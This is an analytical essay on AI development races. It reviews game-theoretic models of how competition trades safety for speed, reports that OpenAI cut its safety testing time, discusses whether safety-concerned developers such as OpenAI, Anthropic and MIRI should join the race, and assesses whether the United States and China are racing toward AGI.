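Armstrong and colleagues treated safety as a single choice made before the race. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, divided the race into rounds and let players copy whoever was doing well. In a simulated population of 100, pairs of players race for a large prize and earn something each round. Playing safe reduces a player's earnings every round. An unsafe player avoids this loss and, in the main example, moves 1.5 times as fast, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings, or be caught and earn nothing that round. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

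In a short race where the final prize far outweighs the earnings along the way, two unsafe players split the prize just as two safe players would. They reach it v times sooner, where v is the speed of unsafe work relative to safe work, but keep it only with probability 1 − p, where p is the probability of a setback. As a pair, they would do better to be safe if v(1 − p) is below 1. With v = 1.5, that means a setback risk above 33%.

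Unsafe play can benefit an individual player at much higher risks, because an unsafe player takes the whole prize from a safe one. Suppose half of all opponents are safe. A safe player gets half the prize against safe opponents and nothing against unsafe ones. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against safe opponents and half against unsafe ones, which is three times as much on average before counting its speed (v) and its risk of a setback (p). Unsafe play therefore loses its advantage only when v(1 − p) is below 1/3, which here means a setback risk above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, players copy each other's unsafe work and end up worse off on average. Han and colleagues concluded that regulation is needed in this range, but is of no use above it and may do harm below it.

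Steady earnings matter more when the prize is a long way off. At a setback risk of 60%, unsafe players dominate a short race, while safe and conditionally safe players dominate a long one. So believing that timelines are short could make a race more dangerous, even if the belief is wrong.

The advice to leave low-risk racing alone depends on what counts as welfare. Han and colleagues use the players' average earnings, and by that standard a 30% chance of a setback is worth accepting for the sake of speed. That standard makes sense when the setback is a start-up going bankrupt, but not when it is a disaster that could kill people who never joined the race.

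### Is a close race the most dangerous kind?

In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, if capabilities are public, the danger is greatest when the top two teams are level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, finds that a race with a clear leader can be more dangerous. It models two states competing to deploy a risky technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level over time. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chances of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. At the top level of knowledge, there is no danger left.

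A state that is behind may gamble on technology it barely understands because it has little other chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so it becomes more careful. This happens only if enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a decent chance of success. A laggard that has no real chance, or that could live with losing, will wait, and catching up then raises the risk.

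The results differ because in the earlier model the more capable team always wins once capabilities are public, while Stafford and colleagues give the weaker side a chance to win by luck. Their version seems closer to how states deploy weapons. It also makes me doubt any general rule that a big lead is safer than a small one, or the reverse.

Stafford and colleagues also show that safety research can make disaster more likely. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above 17%, the laggard may hold back, and above 20% the leader may too. A small safety improvement that brings the risk from just over 17% to just under it therefore raises the overall chance of disaster, because a laggard that might have held back now always deploys. A large enough improvement still lowers it.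 They found that this problem is worse at low enmity, since very hostile states would deploy the dangerous version anyway.

Reducing enmity never increases the risk in either model, so it is the safest recommendation to draw from them. However, neither model covers how two governments or companies that distrust each other could do it.

### Would a worse catastrophe make anyone slow down?

One might hope that if the possible disaster were bad enough, nobody would race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argued that its size may make no difference. Two players can each deploy AGI worth V at a cost of I. Deployment is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, both players lose D, whoever deployed. In a race where the winner takes everything:

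- the leader expects πV − (1 − π)D − I
- the follower expects −(1 − π)D

The term with D is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I. If π is 0.5, I is 1 and D is 100, each player wants to deploy first once V is above 2, although deploying has a positive expected value only if V is above 102. Tan calls the range between 2 and 102 the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the upper limit moves to 1,002 and the lower limit stays at 2, so the players behave as before but their expected value is negative over a much wider range of V.

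A player that thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's has another reason to hurry. If it gives itself a 60% chance of success and its rival 50%, leading is worth an extra 10 when D is 100 and an extra 100 when D is 1,000. In this case, a bigger potential catastrophe speeds up the race.

The cancellation holds only if the alternative to deploying is letting the rival deploy. Take V = 10 in the example where both players have a 50% chance. Deploying gives an expected payoff of −46 and letting the rival deploy gives −50, so deploying looks better. But if neither deploys, both get 0. A player that expects its rival to wait should also wait, because D is so large. Tan takes the race as already under way and the rival's acceleration as given, which rules out both players holding back. This reasonably describes a player who is sure the other will go ahead, but it doesn't show that rational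 players must race.

In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh reached nearly the opposite conclusion by letting two firms change speed, pause or resume at any time. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger while the most advanced AI stays within what safety research can handle, but beyond that point a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate risks, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both possible equilibria, and at high risks racing is no longer an equilibrium.

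I don't find this very reassuring, because the risk can be quite large and still count as low. In the simplest version, the danger is constant once AI gets ahead of safety research. If racing makes both firms' profits grow ten percentage points a year faster than pacing does, they earn more by racing as long as the disaster rate is below 10% a year. These firms count only their own lost profits, and would behave better if they also cared about everyone else.

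Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model too. If a firm can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to measure how much of the added risk comes from the contest for the prize. Developers go too fast partly because each wants to win the prize and partly because each bears only some of the danger its speed creates. In Gan's main example, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The contest explains 65% of that difference in risk, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. Both shares are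 averages, because the contest's share depends on which of the two causes is removed first.

The figures illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that developers would choose to go that fast. The result shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but not whether competition is that strong.

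Gan's treatment of openness clears up some of the disagreement about information. If all developers published their capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and they would slow to the coordinated pace. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how capable their rivals are but can't use what those rivals know. Sharing the leader's knowledge can therefore reduce the danger even though revealing who is ahead can increase it. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals read what they publish.

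### What the models take for granted

The 2013 model assumes one winner and no reward for coming second. That assumption may be wrong, as the disagreement over finish lines in AGI development suggests, and it matters a lot. In Tan's model, if the follower gets nothing, the AI has to be worth 2 before players rush to deploy it. This threshold rises to 4 if the follower gets a quarter of the value, and to 10 if the follower gets 40%. With an equal split, players have no reason to rush. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the public-information case from Armstrong and colleagues to study a promise by the winner to share its profits.

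The 2013 model also has a fixed tradeoff between speed and safety, in which each unit of safety lowers a team's capability by one unit. Some precautions do slow a team down, such as waiting another month for test results. Others make the product better, since customers want AI that follows instructions and doesn't embarrass them. Competition could therefore encourage the kinds of safety that customers notice and discourage the kinds that matter only in a rare catastrophe. This difference might be the most important thing to know about a commercial race, but a model with a single quantity for safety can't represent it.

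In that model, no one can learn from an accident either, because the first AI ends the race. Tan considers smaller disasters, often called warning shots, and predicts that they won't slow the race unless governments respond by changing the payoffs. Tan argues that a warning shot raises people's estimate of D, which cancels out. But an accident could also make developers less confident that their own AI is safe, and that effect doesn't cancel out. If π falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the value at which players rush to deploy rises from 2 to 4. This is still far below the level at which deployment would be worthwhile, so Tan is right that accidents alone may not be enough, though they would have some effect.

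### Do real competitors cut corners?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a game much like the one in the 2019 model. In each round, paired players chose between a safe step and an unsafe one that was 1.5 times as long and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the probability that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

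The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference, and people's general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafe steps more often, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the full analysis, the effect of race position was statistically significant only when the researchers also accounted for each player's first choice. They hadn't planned these analyses beforehand. Because every pair was competing, the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without a rival.

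Military rivalry sometimes overrides caution, but not always. Stafford and colleagues note that aviation accidents killed more than 15,000 people on American soil during the Second World War, as the military rushed to adopt new aircraft. They also note that, as of 2022, the major military powers had held back from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of terrible mistakes. Rivalry between those powers was already intense by then.

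For AI companies, the most direct evidence is a Financial Times report from April 2025 about OpenAI. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary, eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and other groups had recently been given only days to evaluate models and that the tests had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testing time fell from six months for GPT-4 in 2023 to sometimes less than a week. One current tester called the change reckless.

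When a journalist asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the new version no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A framework can specify which dangers to test for, but pointing to one doesn't answer the complaint that testers have too little time.

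The race models predict a cut like the one from six months to a week. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) linked the cut to competition in its headline. But the report compares one company's models at different times, and more than the level of competition changed between them. GPT-4 was a large and unfamiliar step, while some later models may have needed fewer new tests. Automation can also make testing faster without making it worse, though that wouldn't explain why insiders thought it had become less thorough. Tan also cites as evidence that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of future AI, in May 2024. But the team's two leaders had just resigned, so competition is only one possible explanation. A better test would compare how long a company spends testing similar models when a rival is close behind and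 when it isn't, and how many serious faults people find after release.

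## Should a developer who fears unsafe AI race to build AGI itself?

A careful team that enters a race usually gives up some of its care to win. Entering might still be right if somebody will build AGI anyway, because staying out would leave the work to people who worry less about safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both started from a version of this argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, once wanted to build Friendly AI first, but it has abandoned that plan and now wants governments to stop everyone from building AGI.

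### The case for joining

Sam Altman made the argument to Elon Musk in a May 2015 email. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints the email, which came out in a later lawsuit. Altman thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would get start-up-like pay if it worked. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation.

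OpenAI opened that December as a nonprofit. The founders wrote in the launch announcement, reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), that it was hard to predict when human-level AI would come within reach. They wrote that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Co-founder Greg Brockman hoped to shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company", according to a message in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*.

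Such an institution could have stuck to safety research and advice. OpenAI rejected that option in its 2018 Charter, saying it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affects society.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a more detailed reason for building frontier models, which is that safety researchers need them. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a human judge them. Methods that work now may stop working as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need them to prove it. Renting access to another company's model isn't enough, because researchers need the model itself to study its internals or retrain it.

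A careful developer might also do some good without winning. *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists igniting a "race to the top" on safety as one of Anthropic's values. The idea is that customers, regulators and prospective employees come to expect what the most careful company does, so other companies have to copy it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in TIME's *Inside Anthropic* that the way the company competes could start such a race. A company with some of the best models can also expect governments to listen when it recommends a law.

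Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes this position as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The bet depends heavily on powerful AI coming regardless, and a company that builds frontier models helps make that true.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

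OpenAI's promise follows from the case for joining the race. If the aim is for careful people to build AGI first, it shouldn't much matter which ones do. The promise would also merge two teams late in the race, and mergers generally reduce the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to AGI, at a time when its own success might also look near. And if two careful companies were level, the clause wouldn't determine which should give way.

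In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles for the company and didn't mention the clause. He instead expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That is a weaker commitment, since a company can pause alongside its rivals and then resume competing.

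Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. This goes slightly further than the documents do. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the promise to step aside intact, and Altman did not withdraw it. But he left the clause out of the new principles without explaining why, which is odd because he promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change. A rival would be unwise to rely on the promise.

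Other parts of the founding statements have changed too. In 2015 the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy of the announcement on OpenAI's own site (OpenAI, 2015) has the same sentence without "safely". Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company also removed the word from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. These omissions don't prove that OpenAI's engineers are less careful. The restructuring matters more, because the founders had said that not needing to make money was what allowed OpenAI to put humanity first.

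Anthropic's account was still online in July 2026, though the company's position has changed since it was written. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Holding back the model was a sacrifice for a young company, but it would be much harder for a company that depends on selling frontier models. Desmarais put Anthropic's valuation in April 2026 at $800 billion, level with OpenAI's.

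### How much good would joining have to do?

Suppose that AGI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if a careful developer builds it first, and a 30% chance if anyone else does. If the careful developer stays out, the risk is 30%. If it joins and has a 30% chance of winning, the risk is

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 30% = 24%

So joining lowers the risk by 6 percentage points. But another competitor may also speed up the race, leaving every developer less time for safety. Joining helps only if the faster race adds less than 6 points to everyone's risk.

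These figures are invented, and people on different sides would change different ones. The table shows what happens if we change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Risk if it stays out | Risk if it joins | Added risk that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30% | 24% | 6 points |
| Racing makes the careful developer less careful, so its own risk is 25% | 30% | 28.5% | 1.5 points |
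| It has only a 10% chance of winning | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| If it stayed out, a fairly careful developer (15% risk) would have its 30% chance of winning | 25.5% | 24% | 1.5 points |
| Rivals copy its precautions, which lowers their risk to 27% | 30% | 21.9% | 8.1 points |

The developer's effect on its rivals' risk matters more than its effect on its own, because it has a 70% chance of losing. A one-point change in its rivals' risk changes the total by 0.7 points, while a one-point change in its own risk changes the total by 0.3. A careful company can therefore do harm overall if it makes everyone else hurry, and even a company that never wins can do good if the others copy its precautions.

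The added risk may be easier to think about in terms of time. If another year of safety research before AGI would lower everyone's risk by 12 points, a developer that brings AGI forward by six months adds 6 points, which cancels the whole benefit of joining in the original example. If another year would lower the risk by only 2 points, the same six months adds only 1 point, and joining looks good. So people who expect safety research to achieve a lot with more time should be more reluctant to join, unless they also think the research can't be done without frontier models.

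The 30% risk of staying out is also disputed, because it depends on the assumption that AGI is coming anyway. Suppose the careful developer could instead use its money and reputation to campaign for a lasting halt. A 20% chance of success would lower the risk from 30% to 24%, the same benefit as joining. The developer could do both to some extent, but it is harder to convince a government that nobody should build AGI while hiring people to build it.

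### What entrants do to the race

The main worry about the careful developer is that every entrant thinks it is the careful one. OpenAI's history illustrates this. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AI first. In a September 2017 email that Internal Tech Emails also reprints, Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship. They then told Musk that the company structure under discussion could give him the same kind of control.

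Musk later started his own AI company, xAI, and a group of OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic. So within a decade, distrust of the likely winner had helped create several competing companies where there had been one feared leader. Each founder may have had good reasons to distrust the others. But they can't all be more careful than the rest, and outsiders can't easily tell which of them is.

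Suppose three groups enter one after another, each believing that its AI would be 20 points safer than anyone else's and that it has a 30% chance of winning. Each entry adds 2 points to everyone's risk, so each group calculates that entering lowers the risk by 4 points overall. If none of their AIs is actually safer than the rest, the risk rises from 30% to 36%, even though each group's decision looked reasonable at the time.

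Money can affect founders' judgement even when they are aware of the problem. Brockman and Sutskever admitted in the same email that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions. They hadn't pushed harder on who would control AGI because they thought their equity was good enough. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on that company's 2023 account, Matuschak objects that the account doesn't discuss the incentives of the company's founders, funders and employees, all of whom would face strong pressure to accelerate. He also objects that it doesn't explain why other developers would pay attention to the company's safety work.

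Safety-minded researchers have also done much to advance capabilities. In 2019, several of Anthropic's future founders worked out scaling laws, which describe how AI improves predictably with more data and computing power. Partly because of this result, the team led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model. Another example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Anthropic considers this safety research, and it makes models more helpful and less harmful. It also makes them much easier to sell, which brings in money to train the next ones.

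Anthropic acknowledged that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and its precautions included keeping most of its capabilities research unpublished. Nobody can say with much confidence how much Anthropic's entry sped up the race. Its early decision to hold Claude back provides evidence for both sides. Other companies' public models came close to Claude within about a year, so Anthropic was probably right that they would advance without it. But this also means that holding Claude back delayed the public competition by a year at most.

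The evidence for a race to the top is also mixed. Other companies eventually followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks, which set out what a developer will do as its models become more dangerous. But *Don’t rely on a “race to the top”* notes that Meta's framework came 17 months after Anthropic's. The essay therefore also argues for regulation to raise the minimum standard, since the least careful developer may cause the disaster.

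In early 2026, Anthropic refused to give the United States government unfettered access to its AI for military use. Desmarais reported that the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War on 28 February. Some users then boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude. The dispute was about how the government could use AI rather than about losing control of it, but it suggests that a careful company can win some customers by refusing a request while losing a large customer to a rival.

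### Being ahead on safety and being ahead on AGI

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, MIRI originally planned to work out how to make AI safe before anyone built a powerful one, and only then to build it. In 2008 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, called this plan risky in a comment on one of Yudkowsky's blog posts. He argued that without a concrete AGI design to work on, researchers would probably miss important parts of the safety problem. He also expected a full solution to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that waited for one would probably lose the race.

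Legg wanted to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, because it would probably be the one that mattered. He preferred a machine that would probably kill us to one that almost certainly would. Yudkowsky thought that people who focused on their rivals would never see what the problem required. He argued that if an AI needs a certain level of safety to avoid killing everyone, finishing ahead of a more reckless team achieves nothing if your own AI falls slightly short of that level.

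Their underlying disagreement was about how risk depends on safety effort. If each extra precaution lowers the risk a little, Legg is right that a partly safe AI is better than a careless one. But if nearly every design below some standard is fatal, the careful developer's risk might be 95% instead of 10%, and winning the race would hardly help. The calculation above favours joining the race only in the first case.

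Fox and Sotala objected in 2013 that a group ahead on safety theory need not be ahead on building AGI. MIRI's leaders came close to saying this about themselves that October, when they discussed their plans with outside critics. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky gives the mission as "just go do it", since civilisation didn't seem to be handling the problem on its own. Muehlhauser thought the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably a massive jumble of machine learning and narrower algorithms, rather than a system designed for safety from the ground up. If so, MIRI had chosen the slower route and would have needed a very large lead to win the race.

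Yudkowsky said that the first safe AI didn't have to come from MIRI. But he had little hope of handing MIRI's results to an ordinary AGI project at the last minute, because he thought the builders would need to care about safety from the start. Dario Amodei, one of the questioners, doubted that an AI containing opaque, neural-network-like parts would necessarily be dangerous. Anthropic, which he later co-founded, took the opposite approach to MIRI's by building such systems and studying them. This answers Legg's complaint about the missing design, and Fox and Sotala's about falling behind, by giving up the requirement that made MIRI's plan safe, which was to solve the problem before building anything powerful.

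### From building it first to stopping everyone

*Announcing MIRI’s new CEO and leadership team* describes MIRI's shift in 2023 towards communicating with the public, with technical research no longer its top priority. In its strategy update the following January, MIRI (2024) made its policy goal an agreement between major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless people.

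MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons for the change. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time and, "relatively speaking", more hopeful about agreements between governments. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had helped by getting policymakers to talk about extinction from AI, which few had done before. By December, MIRI (2024) thought an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier research.

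In Yudkowsky's old terms, this was a move from a local strategy, which one group could carry out, to one that needs the major powers to cooperate. He still believed that the first superintelligence might decide everything, but he had lost confidence that any group could make it safe on the first try. The race argument gives a developer a reason to race only if that is possible. The title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes no exception for careful builders.

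The change makes sense with pessimistic figures in the earlier calculation. Suppose the risk is 90% if the careful developer wins and 95% otherwise. Joining the race with a 30% chance of winning then lowers the risk by only 1.5 percentage points, even if joining doesn't speed anything up. A campaign with a 2% chance of achieving a lasting halt lowers it by 1.9 points. So someone who thinks nobody knows how to build AGI safely can prefer to campaign for a halt even if they fully expect the campaign to fail.

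Most defenders of joining the race don't accept those figures. Anthropic considers a wide range of scenarios plausible, including ones in which existing safety methods are nearly sufficient, and thinks the way to find out which is true is to experiment on real systems. *The Checklist*, an essay written from inside the company, argues that Anthropic's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, so running short of computing power or missing a breakthrough would set back safety too. Defenders can also point out that no international halt exists, and that a careful developer would not stop the others by leaving the race.

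Developers who join the race can defend their choice even if the pessimists are right. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that if AI safety turned out to be essentially unsolvable, its role would be to provide evidence of this and sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. On this view, joining is partly a way to gather evidence for a halt. Governments might well take a warning more seriously from a company that stood to lose billions by it than from a small nonprofit that had held the same concerns for twenty years.

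But the warning might come too late. Anthropic wrote that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. Its staff would then have to recognise weak or ambiguous signs of danger and act on them against the company's commercial interests, possibly while a rival released a better model. Anthropic's stated rule was to assume that it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. That rule is hard to reconcile with training steadily more powerful models, unless the company can tell in advance which model will be the first dangerous one.

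MIRI and the developers should still be able to agree that a developer building AGI only because others will build it anyway has no reason to continue once an enforceable agreement stops the others. If the developer opposes such an agreement, or asks for terms that would let it keep its lead, fear of unsafe AI is probably not its main reason for building.

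## Are the United States and China racing to AGI, and would winning bring safety?

American developers who expect somebody else to build AGI if they don't are often thinking of China. The national version of the race argument replaces the careful developer with a democratic country, usually the United States, and the rival with an authoritarian one. Supporters say an American victory would protect democracy, and some add that a comfortable lead would give researchers time to make the AI safe. Critics doubt that China is racing to AGI, and worry that the United States will start a race by acting as if one were already under way.

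### The case for an American lead

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described a discussion at West Point, the US military academy, about whether the military might try to prevent advanced AI because of the risk of an intelligence explosion. The cadets and staff generally agreed that it would not, because prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Tomasik (2013) quoted this account in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* while wondering whether it was wise to discuss AI arms races in public.

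Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage, so the survival of the free world was at stake. He wanted a trillion-dollar programme to expand computing power and energy supply and keep the United States ahead. He also thought a lead would help with safety, because a country well ahead can slow down without losing its lead and do extra alignment work during the intelligence explosion. It could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

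Dario Amodei described a similar plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which he called an "entente strategy" and credited to a draft from RAND, a research institute. As Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarises it, a coalition of allied countries would build up its AI quickly and restrict its rivals' access to the most important chips. Authoritarian countries could either become liberal democracies and share in AI's economic benefits, or face a coalition with a superior military.

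In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Two months later, *The Manhattan Trap* noted that the proposal had so far had little influence on military or industrial policy. Most American politicians wanted to keep a general technological advantage over China, which doesn't require building AGI first.

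Politicians of both parties talk about a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes two senators, a Republican and a Democrat, who both spoke of wanting to beat China at the same hearing in May 2025. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan that July. In September 2026, while playing down calls for a slowdown, Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was leading China and everyone else. Later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

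It is less clear that the administration is trying to win a race to AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning means the world runs on American technology rather than China's. On that view, selling chips to China can be part of winning, whereas a government determined to reach AGI first would be unlikely to sell its main rival the chips to build it. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) says national security experts were angry when the administration resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. The administration later allowed sales of H200 chips too, under certain conditions.

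### Is China trying to get there first?

In 2017 China's government set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and in 2018 Xi Jinping ordered the country to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". But a country can lead in AI by having the best robots and the most automated factories, without being the first to build AGI.

More recent policy documents suggest that China's government has this broader aim. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative aims to spread AI through existing industries, and its most urgent priorities are economic growth and the problems of an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 does mention general AI, but commits the country only to "explore development paths" for it. The government also hasn't tried to bring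 the country's computing power together, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require.

The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, but their companies have much less money for it than American companies do. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Prominent Chinese scientists disagree with the American companies about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, both think that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world.

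Some evidence does suggest that China is racing to AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. The investment shows that AI is a national priority, though the money could as easily go to factory robots as to AGI. The travel advice is stronger evidence, since the movement of talented researchers between countries was one reason Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave in 2025 for thinking there was no race yet. They also pointed to low government investment in frontier systems and to the many models still released for anyone to download. If China began to restrict researchers' movement and model releases, and invested heavily in frontier systems, the case that it was racing would be much stronger.

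*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews this debate and concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. This conclusion covers only what China says and does in public. A secret project is possible, though it would need many chips, which are hard to hide.

The shortage of chips also makes China's intentions harder to judge. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on reaching AGI through ever more computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese companies, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is the main reason they aren't racing, American export controls may be partly responsible, and China could change course once it has enough chips. If the government just cares more about economic growth, better access to chips would make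 less difference. The evidence fits both explanations, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether selling chips to China is safe.

### Who says there is a race?

*When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, traces how the American technology industry has used the story of a race with China. One of the four also wrote the Transformer article, which draws heavily on the paper. According to the article, Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In its comments on the Trump administration's Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the country to argue for every policy the company wanted, including looser copyright rules for training data.

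Other companies have used the story to oppose safety laws. In 2024 California was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to safety-test powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. Firms that sell to the military also benefit from the story. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and its chief executive has told Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI three to one.

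People can use the race with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China can't catch up. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The goal of beating China is therefore little help in choosing a policy until someone explains what winning means.

The story could still be true, since a company can profit from a true warning. Some of its believers also had nothing to sell. Officials in the Biden administration told Axios reporters that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead. Many feared that AGI was close and that the first country to reach it would gain lasting dominance. The article's publisher also has a stake in the debate. The article acknowledges that the publisher's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported some of the organisations that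 shaped the administration's policy.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, argues that the real race is between American companies. This matters for safety because beating China would not remove the pressure that these companies put on each other. Chinese officials may also see a national race even if Washington has no plan to build AGI, because they would have good reason to care more about what American companies are building than about who is directing them.

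### When would each side prefer restraint?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identified four assumptions behind the case for racing:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- A country that controls AGI while its rivals don't gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- A country's security depends heavily on who gets that advantage.
- Some other country is racing, or is likely to.

They asked whether racing is in a country's own interest, leaving aside whether it is good for the world. They started with payoffs that support the case for racing, then revised them three times. The table gives one country's payoffs, and its rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

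| Version | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Race | Race |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Race | Race |
| Winning is also worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Either | Race |
| Cooperation brings extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Hold back | Race |

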